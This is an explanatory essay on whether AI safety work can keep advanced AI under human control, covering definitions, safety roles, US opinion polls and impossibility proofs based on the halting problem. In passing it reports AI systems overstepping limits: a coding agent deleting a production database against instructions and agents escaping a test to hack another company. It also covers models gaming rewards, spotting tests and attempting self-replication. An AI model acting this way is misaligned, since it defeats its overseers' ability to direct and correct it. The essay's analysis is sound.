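# Whether AI safety work can keep AI under human control, and why the public doubts it

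## What controlling AI means, and whose job it is

AI safety is the field of research, testing and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field work for companies, universities and governments, and part of their job is to keep humans in charge of AI systems as those systems become more capable. Sceptics ask how people could control something more capable than themselves.

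Control of an AI system, in the ordinary sense, is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it, even when it would otherwise act differently. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. They can also stop a system whose actions they can't predict, just as someone who always loses to a chess program can still close it whenever they like.

Stopping an AI is the simplest form of control. For example, a shop might take its chatbot offline after it promises refunds that the shop does not offer. Experts disagree about whether stopping will stay simple. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 35% of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Correcting a system means changing what it does and having the change last, as when someone tells an email assistant to stop copying in their manager and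 it never does so again. Prediction means knowing beforehand what a system will do. A school might want to know before term starts whether a tutoring program will simply give pupils the answers. Control can also mean making sure that a system has acceptable aims. An assistant with such aims, asked for the cheapest flight, would leave out one that required two nights on an airport floor, without being told to. Control also covers the companies that build AI, much as a medicines regulator makes a drug company run trials before it sells a pill.

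Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. An aligned system does what people want without anyone stepping in. The ability to step in matters when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell whether it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "control" more narrowly to mean monitoring a system after its developers have built it and intervening where needed.

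Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the systems must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

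Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, show that whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. A coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the European code, that arguably counts as loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, such as the wiped database. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Sceptics usually have something much closer to the strict kind in mind.

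They also usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reserves the term for a stronger system, one that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion" (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as taking place across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. The gains from one cycle must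 add to the capacity for the next, so heavy use of AI in a laboratory is not enough by that definition.

### How developers make a model

When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can in principle find the faulty line and rewrite it, but current AI models have no such line. Developers start with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and by the end the weights hold many patterns that nobody wrote down.

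In a second stage, developers shape the model for use. They train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. The reward sometimes comes from human judgements, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right.

A reward can reinforce something other than what the developer intended. Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report gives two examples. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but didn't make it correct more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

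Both systems looked fine during training, when the agent reached the coin and evaluators liked the answers. Only a different test exposed the problem. Controlling AI therefore takes research as well as careful programming, because developers have to find out by experiment what they have built. Those experiments have to differ from training in ways that can reveal such problems, and they are getting harder to run because models now often distinguish a test from real use.

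### The jobs, and who can overrule them

Safety staff are the people companies, institutes or governments employ to study, test or limit the dangers of AI. Their job titles overlap and their weekly work varies, but their output is fairly concrete.

Alignment researchers try to change how models behave and to explain that behaviour. In an ordinary week, a researcher might do a small training run with altered feedback, compare the model before and after, and write up what changed, if anything. Some researchers study a model's weights directly and look for the internal patterns behind a behaviour. Alignment researchers report to research managers, who allocate computing time and decide which findings are used in commercial models.

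An evaluator designs and runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators write tasks, run models through them, read the transcripts for signs that a model found a loophole, and report the scores. They also have to describe the set-up, because results can depend heavily on the tools and software around the model, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the Singapore Consensus. OpenAI treats the abilities a model shows in a one-off test as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of it. Evaluators outside the company have less power than their role might suggest, since OpenAI's framework says the company "may" seek their opinions to assist its own advisory group.

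Company risk officers are closer to decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and receives staff complaints about breaches of it. The main product is a Risk Report every three to six months, which specialists inside the company draft and colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the risk officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway.

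At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The committee can halt a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness in December 2025 (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). By August 2026 it had dissolved the Preparedness team and moved its duties elsewhere, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

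Scientists at government institutes do much the same work as evaluators, but for a public employer. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published results on whether two commercial models could carry out the steps an AI system would need to copy itself elsewhere. The models did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly on the other steps. The institute also builds testing software that others can use. Governments set an institute's remit and budget and can change both. A bad test result does not automatically stop a release. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most risk management in the industry was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

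A policy specialist works on those laws and their supporting standards. In a given week, the specialist might brief legislators, comment on a draft bill, or propose a rule on which incidents companies must report. Some of the work is careful reading. Stix and colleagues, for example, reviewed 130 works to find out what people mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one official definition, but judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Legislators and ministers can ignore the specialist's work, as can executives when the specialist works for a company.

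### Four doubts that sound alike

"They will never be able to control it" can express at least four different beliefs, which require different evidence and lead to different advice.

One is the impossibility claim, which says that no method could control advanced AI. Because this claim is about what is possible in principle, it has to be judged mainly by argument, especially by whether the premises of a supposed proof describe systems that anyone would actually build. Experiments on current models are weaker evidence, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one, and a failed method may only show that researchers need a better one.

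A more modest doubt is that control is possible but will come too late. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the worry that recursive self-improvement could accelerate AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. One of Anthropic's warning thresholds is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings what used to take two, and automated research is a plausible cause. Researchers disagree about whether and when such a process will start, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). People who hold this doubt have a reason to favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

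Others think that the methods exist or soon will, but that companies will not use them. Whether they are right depends on how companies behave, which laboratory results cannot show. The relevant evidence is what companies spend on safety, whether they delay products, and whether they keep promises that turn out to be expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Bengio and colleagues give the doubt some support in the Singapore Consensus, where they write that existing methods could have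 prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. If companies' unwillingness to use the methods is the real obstacle, law is more likely to remove it than a research breakthrough.

Finally, some people expect that the feared systems will never exist. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. But they also note that shortages of data, chips or energy could slow progress, as could diminishing returns or the possibility that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. Current systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, so it is hard to argue that AI will stall at routine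 work. Escaping human control would also require other abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans while people try to stop them. In February 2026 the Safety Report found only early signs of these.

Two people might both call AI safety work futile and agree on almost nothing else. One might believe that superintelligence can't be controlled, which would be a good reason to oppose building it at all. The other might believe that superintelligence will never exist, and so have reason to think that safety staff are wasting their time on it.

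### Two standards of success

People also disagree about what would count as success. One standard is a guarantee against disaster, and the other is a substantial cut in its probability. If safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it would fail the first standard but meet the second, because it would have halved the risk.

The companies promise only to limit the risk of severe harm. Anthropic aims for an industry that keeps catastrophic risks "reliably low" and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the safety of very advanced AI on its own. OpenAI requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "acceptable", and the company itself judges what is acceptable. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

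There is a serious case for demanding more, because small risks add up over time. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 40% over fifty years, and nobody gets a second attempt after a permanent loss of control. But a problem can be tractable, meaning that more work would improve matters substantially, even if nobody ever solves it completely. Controlling AI could therefore still be tractable even if an impossibility proof ruled out guarantees.

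The weaker standard is hard to verify because nobody can observe the probability of an event that has not happened. Any claim to have reduced that probability has to rest on indirect evidence, such as test results, the record of smaller failures and expert judgement.

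## What the public believes about control of AI

Most Americans want their government to keep AI under human control. In a 2025 poll, most also thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. Their reasons are harder to tell from polls. Some may believe that nobody could control AI, while others may think control is possible but doubt that AI companies and politicians will do what it takes.

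### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in September and October 2026, just after a run of alarming news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed.

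In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of the 1,277 adults who answered online said they had followed the calls for a slowdown in AI development. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Of the respondents, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. Asked to choose between two national priorities, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

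In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and a quarter had little or no concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

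The poll that comes closest to the subject of control is by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority.

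Other worries are at least as common as the fear of AI acting on its own. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, 65% feared significant job losses, and 57% thought AI was bad for society.

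The Reuters/Ipsos, AP-NORC and ABC polls all have margins of error of three points or less, so sampling error cannot explain majorities this large. Question wording affects the results much more.

### How wording changes the answer

Between 16% and 73% of Americans seem to fear that AI will end humanity, depending on the question. Quinnipiac asked about concern and got the highest figure. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the lowest, from a survey that asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Politico's pollsters asked more than 2,000 adults in September how big the chance was that AI would end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June, that asked whether extinction was likely. Android Central reported another version of the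 question, from a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll.

| What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds | Landymore |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
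| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| "Almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out | 17% | Landymore |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% | YouGov |

The polls come from different months, some before the September news, but wording probably accounts for much of the spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly say they are "very concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The YouGov question can understate concern, because someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous could still leave it off a list of three in favor of threats such as nuclear war, which 55% picked, and climate change, which 34% picked.

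Support for a halt varies in the same way. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now so advanced that developers should pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who support a pause when asked about it alone evidently prefer a milder option when offered one.

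People who give a strong answer in a poll may not think about the subject much. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it out of their top two.

Campaign groups also run polls, and they choose both the questions and which results to promote. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, about twice the share that chose to stop when Quinnipiac offered four options. The AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for regulation, surveyed likely voters in eight states and ten congressional districts for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). Its samples are large, but they come from politically competitive places and do not represent the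 whole country.

Polls for campaign groups do not always find more support for safety rules, though. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% of 2,000 adults thought companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. That question mentioned no cost, yet when Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour. Support for safety rules therefore does not depend on a campaigner's wording.

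### Whether people think control is possible

In the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced that people "won't be able to control it anymore," according to Android Central.

But 61% in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 24% of respondents called both outcomes likely. Some of them may have meant only that either could happen. Others may think that AI could escape control without being smarter than people.

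The question also combines two predictions, that AI will become extremely advanced and that people will then be unable to control it. Someone could answer "unlikely" because they expect AI to stall or because they expect safety work to succeed. So people who didn't foresee a loss of control aren't necessarily confident that humans could control advanced AI.

Similar questions from 2025 are even less precise. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of more than 4,400 adults, 67% believed that AI would have consequences "beyond our control", according to Futurism. Mass unemployment would fit that description even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about AI dominating humans, but 28% were only "somewhat" concerned, and people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it.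 In one Pew Research Center survey, a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but that kind of control has more to do with choice and privacy than with stopping a superintelligence.

The AP-NORC question is about importance, so it doesn't show whether people think the government can succeed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed about the poll, brought up the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He was talking about his own helplessness, which is different from believing that no one can control AI, just as many people feel helpless about interest rates but don't believe that central banks are powerless.

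The policies people support are some indirect evidence that they haven't given up on controlling AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 86% backed independent safety standards, so at least 59% must have held both views, or about four in five of those concerned. Someone certain that no method could work would have less reason to ask for standards and more reason to want development stopped for good. This evidence is only suggestive, because people sometimes support measures they expect to fail. The 30% who would stop development "until their safety can be evaluated" may not all believe that anyone will ever manage to evaluate it.

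None of these answers distinguishes the belief that control is impossible from the belief that it will come too late, or that companies won't use the methods they have. Surveys could help by asking both whether people could keep advanced AI under control if governments and companies made it their priority, and whether they actually will. Someone who answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second would be doubting institutions, and safety researchers could not change that person's mind with better experiments alone.

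These polls cover only Americans. Opinion might well differ in countries where people trust their government more or where no large AI company is based. Separate surveys cover AI researchers and use more detailed questions.

### Whom Americans distrust

The polls are much clearer about trust. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so.

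That preference affects how much safety work could reassure the public. A perfectly obedient AI system would not reassure someone who mainly fears the person giving it orders. Someone with that fear would want limits on what users and companies can do, along with better ways to correct the system.

People also suspect the companies' motives. In a CBS News/YouGov survey in May 2026, 78% thought that AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power (CBS News, 2026). But 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so about half the public or more must believe both. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought that AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt. Many Americans apparently believe the executives about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

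Most people want the government to act on AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

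People can want AI regulated without trusting the politicians who would write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In the ABC poll, about half trusted neither party. In both polls, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. Only 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation at all. The 28% for the industry is surprising given the low trust in its leaders. Some voters may think that nobody else understands the technology. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, which offered different choices, people most wanted scientific organisations and government regulators to decide how advanced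 AI develops, and technology companies came fourth.

Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, and a person could distrust a chief executive while trusting the evaluator who tests the company's models. But leaders can often overrule safety staff, so people who distrust leaders can reasonably doubt that the staff's work will affect the company's decisions.

### What has changed since ChatGPT

The biggest jump in worry came soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and hardly moved after that. In June 2026 it was 52% again, while 9% were more excited than concerned and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited.

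According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). A longer series from Research!America (2026) also shows that attitudes have worsened. In 2020, about 52% of people agreed that AI had tremendous potential to improve life, and about 33% agreed that it presented significant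 risks. By 2026, 43% agreed about the potential and 49% about the risks. The question gave job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse as examples of risks, so the change may have little to do with fear of losing control.

Young adults' opinions of AI have changed most. Gallup found that 27% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2024, and 47% did in 2026. Yet voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, according to Fox News. Regular use doesn't seem to prevent worry among other people either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI.

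In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% from late 2024 to August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties during that period, so some people may have been judging the government's approach to AI more than the technology. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

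How much the September news added to public concern is uncertain. YouGov headlined its poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest share since March, but the increase was no bigger than the September poll's margin of error. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 53% in September, slightly below its March level. As early as May, 71% of Americans told Economist/YouGov pollsters that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

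General unease about AI was therefore widespread before the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown. Doubts about control may have grown more than that unease, but the 63% who thought people would probably lose control answered in 2025, before any of this news.

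## The argument that control is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that no method could keep a superintelligence under control. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he reached this view after almost a decade of research, and that he now thinks people outside the field "have a lot more common sense about this" than experts do. When the host asked about his well-known 99% chance of human extinction, he said he meant that a controlled superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that the figure is not a precise estimate.

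Yampolskiy (2020) makes this case at length in *On Controllability of AI*. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concentrates on the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. He argues that the burden of proof falls on the optimists, since computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending money on it, and nobody has published a proof that AI control is solvable.

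The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled does not prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for a proof.

### Four kinds of control, and the order to disobey

Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without being asked, because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger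 good.

Yampolskiy thinks explicit control fails because literal obedience is dangerous and some people give malicious orders. Delegated control fails because the AI makes all the decisions, so people are not in control however well it treats them. He criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues that those wiser people might want things nobody alive today would accept, perhaps even an end to having children. Implicit and aligned control lie between the extremes, and in his view they trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

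The trade-off between safety and control is clear at the extremes, but a car that pulls onto the shoulder when asked to stop is safer than one that brakes in traffic, and it still does what the passenger asked. If the passenger can then say "a bit further on" and the car complies, the passenger has lost little control. Yampolskiy sets out to prove that no system can offer full safety and full control with 100% certainty. He allows that a system somewhere in the middle could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which is roughly what AI companies promise.

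Yampolskiy also offers a proof against explicit control, in which a human gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. He concludes that the AI violates an order either way and is therefore out of control. He compares the order to the sentence "This sentence is false".

The paradox shows that nothing can obey every sentence phrased as an order, but the fault lies in the order, which no behaviour could satisfy. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a recruit creates the same paradox and still commands the platoon. Similarly, an operator who has told an AI to disobey can then tell it to switch off, and the paradox has no bearing on whether it will. Yampolskiy separates his example from orders that are merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because obeying the order to disobey also breaks it. That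 logical difference is real, but a designer could handle both orders by having the system ask what the person meant.

Conflicting orders from different people are a more practical problem. If a hospital manager tells an AI to cut costs and a doctor tells it to spare no expense on a patient, it can't fully obey both. Yampolskiy cites Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem limits how good any rule for settling disagreements can be, but imperfect rules can still be used, as they are in elections.

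### Why no program can check all programs

The more serious mathematical argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, and one that keeps adding one to a number never will. It can be hard to tell for a complicated program. Running it gives an answer only if it finishes, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

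Solving the halting problem requires a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop for ever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever", so the procedure would be wrong either way.

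Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the procedure to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. If an author looks up her own book and writes a sequel exactly when the catalogue predicts none, the catalogue will be wrong about that book either way.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure can answer every case correctly. In 1953 H. G. Rice showed that undecidability extends far beyond halting. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. "Does this program ever output the letter X?" is undecidable, and so is "Does this program ever harm anyone?", given a precise definition of harm. The theorem covers only what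 programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that questions about a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, are decidable.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. The final version of their paper appeared in a journal in 2021. They imagine a checker that takes any program and any input and reports whether running the program would harm people. A controller would block the program if the checker reports harm and let it run otherwise. They prove that the checker can't exist, by showing that it would solve the halting problem:

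1. Suppose there is a perfect checker, which always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
4. If T finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its harmful step and hurts nobody.
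5. Give the code of HaltHarm to the checker, without running it. A report of harm means that T finishes, and a report of no harm means that T runs for ever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and any input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect checker.

Suppose T searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless only if the conjecture is true, so a perfect safety checker would have to be able to settle every conjecture of this kind.

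### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, and it shows that no single procedure can judge every possible program. But some individual programs can still be verified. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. They can do this because they write programs simple enough to check.

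The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also applies only to a controller that stops every harmful program and allows every other one. A more cautious controller could block any program it couldn't verify as harmless. It would sometimes block harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through. A controller that blocked everything would be useless, but computability theory doesn't settle how much useful work a less extreme one could allow.

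Alfonseca and colleagues reply to the point about particular programs by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Judging this one machine on every possible input would then be as hard as judging every program. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and if it is connected only to a printer, it can't launch a missile whatever it computes. The proof requires a machine whose harmful act depends on the outcome of an unlimited computation, and a designer can limit both the computation and what the machine can reach.

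Yampolskiy would object even to the printer, because he argued on The Great Simplification that people who read a superintelligence's output give it a chance to manipulate them. This worry is serious, but it comes from human weakness and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that a system simple enough to verify could help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the theorem. They also point out that people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe, even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They write that computability theory cannot answer whether that kind of practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

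Yampolskiy concedes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs", and that in theory researchers could get around Rice's theorem by designing a safe AI from the start. He doubts they will. He notes that a top machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people, of whom about 100 attend its safety workshop. From this he infers a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI, or about 9% if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues.

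This is a forecast about researchers' priorities, and it would change if more of them worked on safety. It is also crude, because a few large companies build the most capable models, and the share of people at a workshop is weak evidence of what those companies do. A better reason for the same worry is that developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so even a company that cares about safety can end up with a system that nobody designed to be checkable.

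### Building AI from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs and conclude that developers should start instead with a small set of components and operations, each proven to have the desired property. Developers would combine these only in ways that preserve the property, which would let them build infinitely many systems that are also proven to have it.

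The method works well for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. Alignment then becomes decidable, because someone could in principle try every input and check every output, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a 40-character sentence, at eight bits per character, has about 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

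A more practical suggestion from Melo and colleagues is to filter the output. A separate program, which they call a judge, examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a safe default. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce a number above 1, which is not a valid probability. A final step that forces every number into the range 0 to 1 prevents this, whatever the network has learned.

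Nobody knows how to write such a rule for harm. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. A developer could train a second neural network as the judge, but would have no proof that the judge was right. Harm can also depend on facts that no judge could find in the output. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction.

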